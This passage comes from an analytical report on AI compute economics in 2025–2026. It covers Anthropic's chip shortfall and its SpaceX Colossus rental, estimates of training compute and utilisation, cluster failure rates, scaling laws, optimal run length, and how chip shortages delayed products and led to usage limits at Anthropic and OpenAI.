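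Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Amodei, thought this caution was inconsistent with Amodei's prediction that AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would probably arrive within one to three years. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run these systems. He argued that even if companies were slow to hire the AIs, the AIs could start their own companies or do AI research.

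Amodei answered that he was surer about the technology than about when it would earn money. An AI might invent a drug quickly, for example, but trials and manufacturing would still take time. A company can't pay this year's rent with revenue that arrives two years late. When Dwarkesh Patel asked about a competitor that bought far more chips, Amodei said it might go bankrupt before the revenue arrived.

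His position is consistent if survival comes first, since being able to pay for a take-or-pay contract depends on when revenue arrives as well as how large it eventually gets. But two of his other points favour larger orders. He said Anthropic had better margins than its rivals, which means it loses more profit when it has too few chips to meet demand. He also said its business customers were less fickle than consumers, which lowers the risk of idle chips. The second point looks weaker now that Anthropic's prospectus has shown how easily many of those customers can leave.

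According to Dylan Patel, Anthropic negotiated a large purchase of TPUs in mid-2025, before Google realised how many it would want for itself. The two leaders of Anthropic's compute team had come from Google. Google raised its chip orders with TSMC several times in six weeks, largely to supply Anthropic. When Google went back for more, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 per cent extra for 2026. Patel called this his own reading of supply-chain data, so the motives are uncertain, but it suggests that Anthropic saw the shortage coming before Google did and still underestimated its own growth.

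### Anthropic outgrows its plan

Anthropic took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Growth at a rate of tenfold per year would have brought its annualized revenue to about $26 billion by the end of May. The figure it announced that month was $47 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Demand had grown faster than even the tenfold rate that Amodei had thought too risky to order chips for.

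In March, Dylan Patel estimated that Anthropic would need four more gigawatts of compute just to serve customers, when it had only 2 to 2.5 in total. He said Amodei had "screwed the pooch" compared with OpenAI. Anthropic was adding as much as $6 billion of annual revenue each month, so ten more months at that pace would add $60 billion. At the margins then reported, serving that revenue would take about $40 billion of compute, at a cost of $10 billion a gigawatt.

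OpenAI made the same criticism in two memos that April. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim reported that the memo to investors had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", and concluded that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, looked right to have made the larger bet. In the other memo, which was internal, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, called Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a "strategic misstep" and said customers were noticing it in throttled and less reliable service, The Decoder reported.

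Anthropic did ration usage that spring, so Dresser's claim had some basis. But both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so OpenAI had a reason to make the gap sound large. According to Quartz (2026), the investor memo put OpenAI's 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. OpenAI therefore had about 1.4 times as much capacity as Anthropic, close to the 1.5 times that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the end of the year. OpenAI's more important advantage was the capacity it had booked for later.

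This kind of shortage is also partly a sign of success. Anthropic ran short because customer demand was higher than almost anyone had expected. OpenAI's larger orders would have looked much less wise if demand from its own customers had not appeared.

### What Anthropic paid for late capacity

Anthropic then signed with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity and with Google and Broadcom for five gigawatts of next-generation TPUs, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. It also rented capacity from CoreWeave. Most of this capacity would take years to arrive, but Anthropic needed chips within weeks.

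SpaceX had some. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, traced how the rental grew through the two companies' announcements and filings.

| Date in 2026 | Capacity | Monthly payment | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | All of Colossus 1, over 220,000 GPUs | Not announced | Not announced |
| June | About 325,000 GPUs in Colossus 1 and 2 | $1.25 billion | After three months |
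| October | More, with delivery due by December | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | From January and March 2027 |

The June price works out at about $5.30 per GPU per hour, more than double the one-year rent for an H100 that spring. But some of the chips were newer and faster than H100s, so comparing by power is fairer. Colossus 1 accounted for more than 300 megawatts. If the other 105,000 or so chips were Blackwells, they would add about 200 megawatts, for a total of roughly half a gigawatt. Anthropic was therefore paying about $30 billion a year per gigawatt. In the March interview, Dwarkesh Patel put the usual cost at $10 to $13 billion.

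This rough comparison suggests that Anthropic paid two to three times the normal rent. Under the newsvendor rule, a company that expected to pay this much for late capacity should have placed an initial order somewhere between the 57th and 67th percentile of its demand forecast, which is above the median, provided it could survive a bad year.

By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by 2029, but the terms are flexible. Once Anthropic can give notice, it has to pay for only another 90 days, or about $9.3 billion at the full rate. It has reportedly already decided to return some older H200 chips.

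But SpaceX can also end the deal, and may if another customer offers more. Elon Musk said SpaceX asked for the short contract term. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers because of the shortage.

In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half its compute bill, under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*). Compute spending rose to 58% of revenue, from 48% in the second quarter.

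If the share had stayed at 48 cents, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less. That would make short-term compute roughly 50 per cent more expensive than the alternative, a smaller premium than the SpaceX rent implies. The true premium could be higher, because Anthropic was also using its chips more efficiently, which hid some of the extra cost. It could be lower if the company devoted more compute to research.

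*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the short-term purchases to Anthropic's change from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third. That explanation leaves out the other main cause Anthropic gave, $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion even with the expensive compute.

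The two quarters fit a prediction Amodei had made in February. He said an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand, because customers use chips meant for research, and makes a loss when it has bought too much compute. "You decide the amount of compute first," he told Dwarkesh Patel, and demand then determines how much is left for research. By this account, the profit in the second quarter came partly from having too few chips.

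### Colossus and the chances of catching up

SpaceXAI, the company that rescued Anthropic, had itself been a late buyer of chips. It started as xAI in 2023, when OpenAI and Google already had large clusters. In 2024 it turned an old appliance factory in Memphis into the Colossus data center. Elon Musk said installing the first 100,000 H100 chips took 122 days and doubling the number took another 92.

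xAI saved time by using an existing building and by bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. But fast construction doesn't help a company that has no chips to install. xAI was buying when the wait for an H100 had fallen to a few months, and it had help from an older order. CNBC reported in 2024 that Musk had redirected 12,000 H100s from Tesla to his social network, X, and xAI. Part of xAI's speed therefore came from Tesla's earlier place in the queue.

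Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at the second Colossus site and suggests that SpaceX could recover its spending in under a month. The $2.7 million can't include the chips, which would cost around $18 million per megawatt at about 480 chips per megawatt and $37,500 each. Recovering the full cost would take much longer, though at Anthropic's rent SpaceX could still do so well before the contract ends.

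xAI caught up in chips, but it ended up with more than it was using for its own models. In the third quarter of 2026, one customer provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5.0 billion. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic. SpaceX had ordered more than its own AI business needed and made money from the excess, as the newsvendor rule predicts when rents rise.

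Anthropic could catch up quickly only because SpaceX had a large cluster to spare. Being able to use almost any chip on offer also helped. Anthropic's software spreads work across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips, though it took "years of significant investment" to build (Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A developer whose models can run only on Nvidia chips would have fewer sellers to choose from.

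Anthropic may have almost caught up in total capacity. Dylan Patel expected it to reach five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026, far more than it had planned and only slightly less than OpenAI. Cloud companies would use some of this capacity to sell Anthropic's models in return for a share of the revenue, so Anthropic couldn't simply switch it to training.

Developers that book chips late can pay higher prices for years. Some AI labs were paying up to $2.40 an hour to rent H100s for two or three more years, although the chips cost only about $1.40 an hour to own and run. A developer with an old five-year contract still pays the earlier price, which Dylan Patel called a "humongous margin advantage". But OpenAI was trying to grow from about two gigawatts to more than six in 2026, so its old contracts covered only about a third of what it would need, and it had to pay newer prices for the rest.

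### How investors judged the two policies

Ordering early makes the most sense when chips are scarce, because a late buyer may pay two or three times as much or lose customers while it waits. Caution makes more sense for a company that can't raise money if its forecast proves wrong. OpenAI's policy worked partly because investors supplied $110 billion after it made its promises. If they had refused, its suppliers would have been building data centres for a customer that couldn't pay.

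Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its May funding round despite its restraint in ordering chips, and even though OpenAI had told them in April about its larger supply of compute. In *Anthropic*, an analysis for the financial data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) described the quality of the business as confirmed but asked what the prospectus would have to show to justify that price. The valuation probably reflects Anthropic's growth more than its ordering policy, since its revenue had multiplied within months.

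The money also allowed Anthropic to change its policy. By November it had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute, with payments due as late as 2045. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, so without further growth it wouldn't cover these payments, let alone salaries.

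Anthropic's growth has already slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. About $213.8 billion of the commitments is less firm than it looks, because it depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or comes with a right to cancel. Those conditions also mean some of the capacity may never arrive.

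Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic secures buildings and power early but waits to order chips until it knows more about its needs. Chips make up most of the cost of a data centre, so waiting reduces the amount of money at risk. Having a finished building also helps a buyer in Nvidia's queue. But the chips may have sold out by the time Anthropic orders them, leaving it with powered buildings and no chips to install.

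Anthropic probably ordered somewhat too little capacity in 2025. It could hardly have planned for growth above tenfold, but it could have expected capacity bought late to be expensive, and its margins were high enough to justify a larger order. It may not have been able to finance one, because it was still spending more cash than it took in and investors had not yet seen its 2026 growth.

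## From a stock of chips to the size of a training run

Once a developer has chips, it can estimate how large a model it could train by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and the run achieves 40 per cent of it:

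10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.776 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, according to NVIDIA, so 10,000 of them would do about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. To match the H100s, the developer would need either nearly 32,000 A100s for the same time or 10,000 A100s for about nine and a half months.

The H100 speed to use for 16-bit training is 989 trillion FLOP/s, half the 1,979 trillion that NVIDIA lists. NVIDIA's figure assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero, which is rarely possible in large training runs. Using it would double the estimated size of the run.

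### How much of the peak speed a run achieves

Engineers measure utilisation from the amount of text a run processes. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Making a prediction takes two of these, and working out how to improve it takes the other four.

For example, Meta trained its first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model at about 380 tokens per second on each A100. Training took 390 billion FLOP per token, so each chip did about 148 trillion useful FLOP/s, or 47 per cent of its peak. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49 per cent, based on a fuller count of the operations.

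*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56 per cent for much smaller runs on H100s. It also cites a practical limit of about 795 trillion FLOP/s for matrix multiplication on an H100, which is only 80 per cent of the official peak even with perfect software. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, achieved 55 per cent on more than 12,000 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

| Model | Chips | Utilisation |
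|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* models | 128 H100s | 56% |
| LLaMA 65B | 2,048 A100s | 49% |
| ByteDance, 175 billion parameters | 12,288 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3 405B, first setup | 8,192 H100s | 43% |
| Llama 3 405B, second setup | 16,384 H100s | 41% |
| Llama 3 405B, long documents | 16,384 H100s | 38% |

The models and chips differ too much for the table to show a simple effect of size, but 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption for a large run on H100s.

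### Llama 3 405B

Meta published unusually detailed figures for Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s.

The eight chips in each server split individual matrices among themselves, which requires the fastest connections. Each group of 16 servers split up the model's layers, so 128 chips worked together on one copy of the model. Meta ran 128 of these groups at once, each on different text, using all 16,384 chips (8 × 16 × 128).

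Meta had also used a setup with half as many groups. Both setups processed 16 million tokens before each update of the model, so each group in the larger setup had half as much work per update. Utilisation fell from 43 to 41 per cent as a result, and twice as many chips trained the model only about 1.86 times as fast.

The training budget was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta measured, 16,384 chips would need 67 days if nothing went wrong. But the run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period. Meta planned 47 of these stops for maintenance and similar work. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and hardware problems caused roughly 78 per cent of them.

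Because the groups had to stay synchronized, a single broken GPU could stop the whole job. Meta regularly saved the model's state and restarted from the last saved copy. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times.

Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the period on useful training. The 41 per cent utilisation is a separate measure of speed while the job is running. Multiplying the two gives about 37 per cent, the figure to use in the formula when the seconds include the stops. The 67 days then become about 75, or longer if Meta used fewer chips for part of the run.

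### Why a developer can't use every chip in one run

A developer's training capacity is the largest run it can complete in a given time with the chips it can use. This is usually much smaller than the run its total stock could support, because some of the chips are serving customers or running experiments. The rest may be in several places, connected by networks too slow for them to be used together in a single run.

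Even within one building, some connections between chips have more capacity than others. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had about 24,000 GPUs in eight blocks. The network within a block could carry all the traffic its chips could send, but the links between blocks could carry only a seventh of it.

Larger clusters have to span several buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network at Meta, where a message to another building takes 30 times as long as one within the same rack. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model in one building and sends only the updates between buildings.

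Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, according to *Gemini* (2023), and did the same for Gemini 2.5 with several groups of 8,960 TPUs (Gemini Team, 2025, *Gemini 2.5*). A large run therefore doesn't have to fit on one site, at least when the developer has thousands of chips in each group and its own network between the data centres, as Google did.

Breakdowns also matter more as clusters grow, because more parts can fail and restarting takes longer. Salpekar and colleagues report that a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. With 100,000 GPUs, they expected a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart after each one. That leaves only 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44 per cent. By this estimate, tripling the number of chips from 32,000 would increase useful training by only about 40 per cent.

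The estimate may be too pessimistic. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, the same rate at 100,000 GPUs would mean an interruption about every 50 minutes, and useful training time would be about 80 per cent even with slow restarts. New clusters may fail more often than established ones, which could explain part of the difference.

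Meta's solution was to restart only the copy of the model with the broken part while the other copies carried on. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the interruption from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful time to 80 per cent. Google uses a similar method. The hardware training Gemini 2.5 failed several times an hour, but each failure delayed training by only tens of seconds, and the chips were computing for 93.4 per cent of the run. About 4.5 per cent of the steps they computed were repeats, so new training took up roughly 89 per cent of the run.

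Slow parts can do more harm than broken ones because they are harder to find. *MCCL* (2026) cites a study in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

Missing parts can also leave delivered chips idle. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google couldn't use a 1,024-chip TPU v3 system until it had installed and tested every chip and cable. From the next generation on, optical switches let Google put each block of 64 chips to work as soon as it was ready. A system built from Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, has 9,216 chips. When it runs four jobs of 2,048 chips each, the other 1,024 are spares that can replace any that fail.

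These losses add up. A developer with 100,000 H100s might use half of them to serve customers and have 30,000 of the rest in one cluster. A 90-day run on that cluster, at 40 per cent utilisation and 95 per cent useful time, would reach about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same calculation with all 100,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation and no lost time would give 3.1 × 10²⁶, more than three times as much.

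### Cluster sizes in 2026

OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta are racing to build single training clusters of more than 100,000 chips, according to *MCCL*. Salpekar and colleagues put the largest training efforts after Llama 3 at 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs.

The computing capacity of the largest data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, according to Epoch AI. It rose from about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus site. By November, a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic had the most power for computing hardware, about 1,037 megawatts (Epoch AI, 2026, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site had 824.

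If all of Prometheus's May capacity trained one model for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, it would do about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, around 60 times the training compute of Llama 3 405B. This is an upper limit because a data centre can, as Epoch AI notes, run many jobs at once or divide its chips among several users.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two developers both increase their capacity r-fold each year, and one is τ years ahead of the other. The leader has today what the follower will have in τ years, so it has r^τ times as much capacity. With fourfold annual growth, a developer with a six-month lead has 4^0.5, or two, times the follower's capacity.

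| Yearly growth | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Threefold | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| Fourfold | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |

Fourfold annual growth is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. But its research capacity grew more slowly in 2025, because OpenAI used a larger share of its chips to serve customers. If, for example, the research share fell from two-thirds to half while total capacity quadrupled, research capacity only tripled. At that rate, a six-month lead would mean 1.7 times as much research capacity.

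The advantage lasts as long as both companies grow at the same rate and the follower stays six months behind. A single late delivery is less serious, because the follower catches up when the chips arrive, but it can still cause problems just before a release. A developer that planned a 90-day run and gets its chips 45 days late has to halve the run or postpone the model.

Instead of training a larger model, the leader could use twice the chips to do the same run in a little over half the time, or to train two models at once.

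### What twice the compute does for a model

A language model predicts the next token by giving each possible token a probability. Its error, called loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured over a large amount of text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent.

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how loss falls as models grow. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

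loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). This is presumably because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors from having too small a model and too little text. *Predict before you train* (2026) gives the original exponents as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

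Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. At the best balance between model size and amount of text, the error above the floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ ÷ (α + β), a result that *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also uses. With the original exponents, this power is about −0.154, so doubling compute reduces the error above the floor by about 10 per cent (2^−0.154 ≈ 0.90).

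The example below assumes a floor of 1.7 and a starting loss of 2.0. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Compute | Loss | Fall in loss from the last doubling | Fall per unit of added compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.970 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 1.942 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 1.918 | 0.024 | 0.006 |

Returns diminish because each doubling of compute removes a tenth of the remaining error above the floor, which is a smaller amount each time, and takes twice as much additional compute as the doubling before. Halving that error would take about 90 times the compute. In the example, a six-month head start at fourfold growth reduces the loss from 2.00 to 1.97, which raises the typical probability assigned to the right token from 13.5 to 13.9 per cent.

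An earlier scaling law, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, gives similarly small gains. It has no floor, and total loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050 (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026), so doubling compute would reduce total loss by about 3.4 per cent.

The exact percentage for Chinchilla is uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that one of the three methods behind the law gave inaccurate estimates and greatly understated their uncertainty. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) altered the model sizes used in the analysis and found that the law's main results held up well. The percentage also changes little with the exponents. If both were 0.35, a doubling would remove 11 per cent of the error above the floor instead of 10.

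A shortage of text would reduce the gain further. Meta's fit for Llama 3 implies that a doubling of compute calls for about 44 per cent more training text. The Chinchilla law assumes that all of this text is new, but a model learns less each time it repeats the same text.

A small fall in loss can still be worth a lot of money. Meta found that scores on a multiple-choice science test followed an S-shaped curve as loss fell, so the same fall in loss can raise a score sharply on the steep part of the curve and hardly at all near the top. Meta used this relationship to predict Llama 3 405B's score from much smaller models, and the prediction was only slightly too low.

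### The argument for waiting

A developer that wants as much compute as possible by a fixed date may do better to start training later. Waiting lets it use faster chips or a bigger cluster but leaves less time to run them. In *The longest training run*, written for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out the best compromise.

Suppose the speed a developer can get grows at a continuous rate g, so that a run starting at time S has speed H₀ × e^(gS) until the deadline T. Its total compute is speed multiplied by time:

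F(S) = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

The best start date is where a small change in S makes no difference to F, so its derivative is zero:

H₀ × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

The part before the brackets is never zero, so g(T − S) must equal 1, and the best run length, T − S, is 1 ÷ g. Each extra day of waiting raises the speed by a fixed percentage but uses up part of the time left. When a long time remains, a day is a small part of it, so the gain in speed outweighs the lost time. This holds until the time left falls to 1 ÷ g.

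If speed triples every year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The best run then lasts 0.91 years, or about 11 months.

| Run length before the deadline | Compute, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% |
| 6 months | 86% |
| 11 months | 100% |
| 18 months | 86% |
| 24 months | 66% |

A six-month run gets 86 per cent of the maximum and frees the cluster five months earlier. The developer can use those months for experiments or another model, which is one reason for real runs to be shorter than the formula recommends.

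Sevilla and colleagues' estimates of the best length for a training run varied widely with what they counted as progress. When they counted only the improvement in chips for a given price, the best length was about 3.6 years. Better training methods shortened this to 1.2 years, and growing budgets to about six and a half months. However, a developer that can add new chips during a run doesn't need to delay the start just because its budget is growing.

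Epoch AI later updated the estimate to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. It assumed that each year better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, and chips do 1.35 times as much for the same price. It also found that training time for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and would reach the limit around 2027 if this continued.

Developers don't seem to choose run lengths this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a LessWrong post, examined 95 training runs and found that their chips were on average two and a half years out of date. Within almost every year, shorter runs didn't use more cost-effective chips, though they should have if developers were trading time for better hardware. The longest run lasted six months, which is consistent with all but the strictest of Epoch AI's limits.

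An Epoch AI researcher replied that developers mostly weigh a model's improvement during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. The researcher still expected few runs to exceed about a year. The formula therefore seems useful as an upper limit but poor as a description of how companies plan.

### When waiting fails

The formula assumes that a developer can buy the chips it wants on the day it wants to start. In a shortage, other companies may already have bought them. Suppose a deadline is 17 months away and attainable speed triples each year. Starting now gives 17 months at today's speed. Waiting six months gives 11 months at 1.73 times that speed, which is equivalent to 19 months at today's speed, a gain of 12 per cent. But the gain disappears if the new chips arrive just over five weeks late, and if they don't arrive at all, the developer has wasted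 six months.

A developer can avoid some of this risk by ordering chips early for later delivery. The formula is about when to start training, but a developer can reserve next year's chips while it trains on the ones it has. It may therefore make sense to order long before the best time to start training.

Waiting also helps little between Nvidia's yearly chip releases, since a short delay may only leave a developer less time to use the same hardware. Waiting was even worse in early 2026 because H100 rental prices were rising, so a developer with a fixed budget could afford fewer chips the longer it waited.

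In theory, developers that rent chips have a stronger reason to wait. Sevilla and colleagues note that such developers could rent a huge number of chips just before the deadline and train very briefly. In practice, doubling the chips doesn't quite double the speed, as Llama 3's training showed, and large clusters can seldom be rented for just a few weeks. A developer with a five-year take-or-pay contract also owes the same rent if it leaves its chips idle and starts later.

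## How shortage delays research and releases

A chip shortage can delay an AI developer's main training run until a large enough cluster is available, make researchers queue for chips to run experiments, and leave the company unable to serve a finished model to everyone who wants it. The public mostly sees the third kind of delay, because companies seldom announce when a training run was supposed to start. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* quotes Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, as saying that the shortage was limiting both product launches and model training, "but these are not visible".

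### Where research compute goes

Most research compute goes to experiments and other preparation rather than the final training run. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI split its compute spending in 2024, using figures the company had shown investors: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion, which brought research compute, including training, to $5 billion, or about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending.

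Epoch AI then estimated what it cost to train the models that OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million. All the final training runs cost about $500 million in total, a tenth of research spending.

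The investor documents dated from September 2024, so they included projections for the end of the year. The two-year assumption matters less. If OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research compute in 2024, the final runs' share would rise to about 12 per cent.

Two much smaller Chinese developers show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the companies' stock-market filings to put the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the useful computation than of the spending, because experiments involve more failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

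A developer that loses some of its research chips can often protect its final training run by cutting experiments. If it loses a fifth of its research compute and the final run needs a tenth of the original total, experiments fall from 90 per cent of that total to 70 per cent, a cut of 22 per cent. The run can start on time, but the researchers will know less about which design works best. If they finish the experiments first, the project is delayed.

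The yearly share understates how many chips a main run needs while it is under way. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's run lasted from about May to September 2024. It also estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later, which implies roughly 200,000 in the middle of 2024. GPT-4.5 would have used 20 to 50 per cent of that fleet for several months.

### Why customers compete with the next model

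By 2025 OpenAI was using about half its compute to serve users, up from roughly a quarter in 2024 if the spending figures are a fair guide. Demand for inference can grow very fast because the number of users and the use per person can both rise. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that ten times as many people using AI ten times as heavily would need close to 100 times the compute.

A shortage of inference capacity can drive customers away immediately, while the harm from a delayed experiment appears months later. According to *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, Sam Altman would have chosen more inference capacity over more training capacity in 2023 if forced to pick, although OpenAI was short of both.

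Three years later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would not have enough compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that does difficult tasks. In the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he told Kantrowitz that the "amount of pain" in deciding how to divide compute "goes up, not down, over time".

Demand also varies by time of day, and a company needs enough chips for its busiest hours. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, and its users need 60,000 of them in the afternoon but 30,000 at night. That leaves 40,000 free around the clock for a long training run. Another 30,000 become free at night, but a synchronised run can't easily grow and shrink every day.

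Those spare chips are better suited to work that comes in separate pieces, such as small experiments or generating artificial training data. They could also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, since much of it is inference.

A company can free chips for its main training run by moving users away from the busiest hours. If peak afternoon demand falls by 10,000 chips, the company can add 10,000 chips to the run all day, even if total use stays the same. Developers reveal little about how they schedule training, but Anthropic tried to move its users away from peak hours in 2026.

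### Anthropic's peak-hour limits

Anthropic began by rewarding use outside busy hours. From 13 to 28 March 2026, it doubled the five-hour usage allowance except from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Those busy hours cover the morning in New York and the afternoon in London, when people in both cities are at work.

On 26 March Anthropic added a penalty for using Claude in the busy hours, when customers would now use up their allowance faster. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on its programming tool Claude Code, announced the change, which he said was "to manage growing demand for Claude". TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) reports that he expected about 7 per cent of users to reach limits they wouldn't have reached before. He advised people to run heavy background jobs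 at other times. Anthropic left the weekly limits unchanged, so it was trying to shift demand more than to reduce it.

In May, on the day it announced its Colossus 1 deal with SpaceX, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans and stopped lowering limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers. It credited the SpaceX deal and its other recent compute deals for the changes. This is strong evidence that a lack of capacity had caused the limits.

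It is less clear whether the shortage also made Claude's answers worse. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of effort Claude put into each task, which saves compute. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said this was a response to users who thought Claude used too many tokens. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis, apparently by a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, which found that Claude had begun to make more mistakes and to read fewer files before editing code.

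Cherny disputed part of the analysis, and Anthropic denied degrading its models to cope with demand. The timing fits a shortage, but a company with plenty of chips might also lower a setting that customers found wasteful.

The Information reported that Claude had become less reliable because server capacity was not keeping pace with demand. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reported that some business customers moved to competitors because of the frequent downtime. OpenAI set new daily limits for subscribers to its $20 plan, and Google restricted free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand in November 2025.

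### What OpenAI postponed in 2023

In May 2023 Altman met about 20 developers in London and told them that a lack of GPUs was delaying many of OpenAI's short-term plans. One of them, Raza Habib, the chief executive of the start-up Humanloop, published an account, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (Habib, 2023). It named several products that were waiting for chips:

- **Longer prompts:** OpenAI had announced a version of GPT-4 that could handle 32,000 tokens at once, but few customers had it. The standard version handled 8,000. In the design OpenAI used, the model compares every token with every other, so four times the text means 16 times as many comparisons.
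- **Fine-tuning:** this lets customers train a model further on their own data. OpenAI was not yet using the methods that make it cheap.
- **Private copies:** customers who paid at least $100,000 in advance could have a copy of a model to themselves, but OpenAI had few chips to put the copies on.
- **Images:** OpenAI had shown GPT-4 interpreting pictures in March 2023 but expected to wait until 2024, when it would have more GPUs, to offer this to everyone.

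Habib's account is second-hand, and *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023) reports that he took it down at OpenAI's request. It is still fairly credible. Altman blamed weak demand, not chips, for the delay in offering ChatGPT's plugins to developers. He is also on record as saying, "We're so short on GPUs the less people use our products the better".

### The staggered release of GPT-4.5

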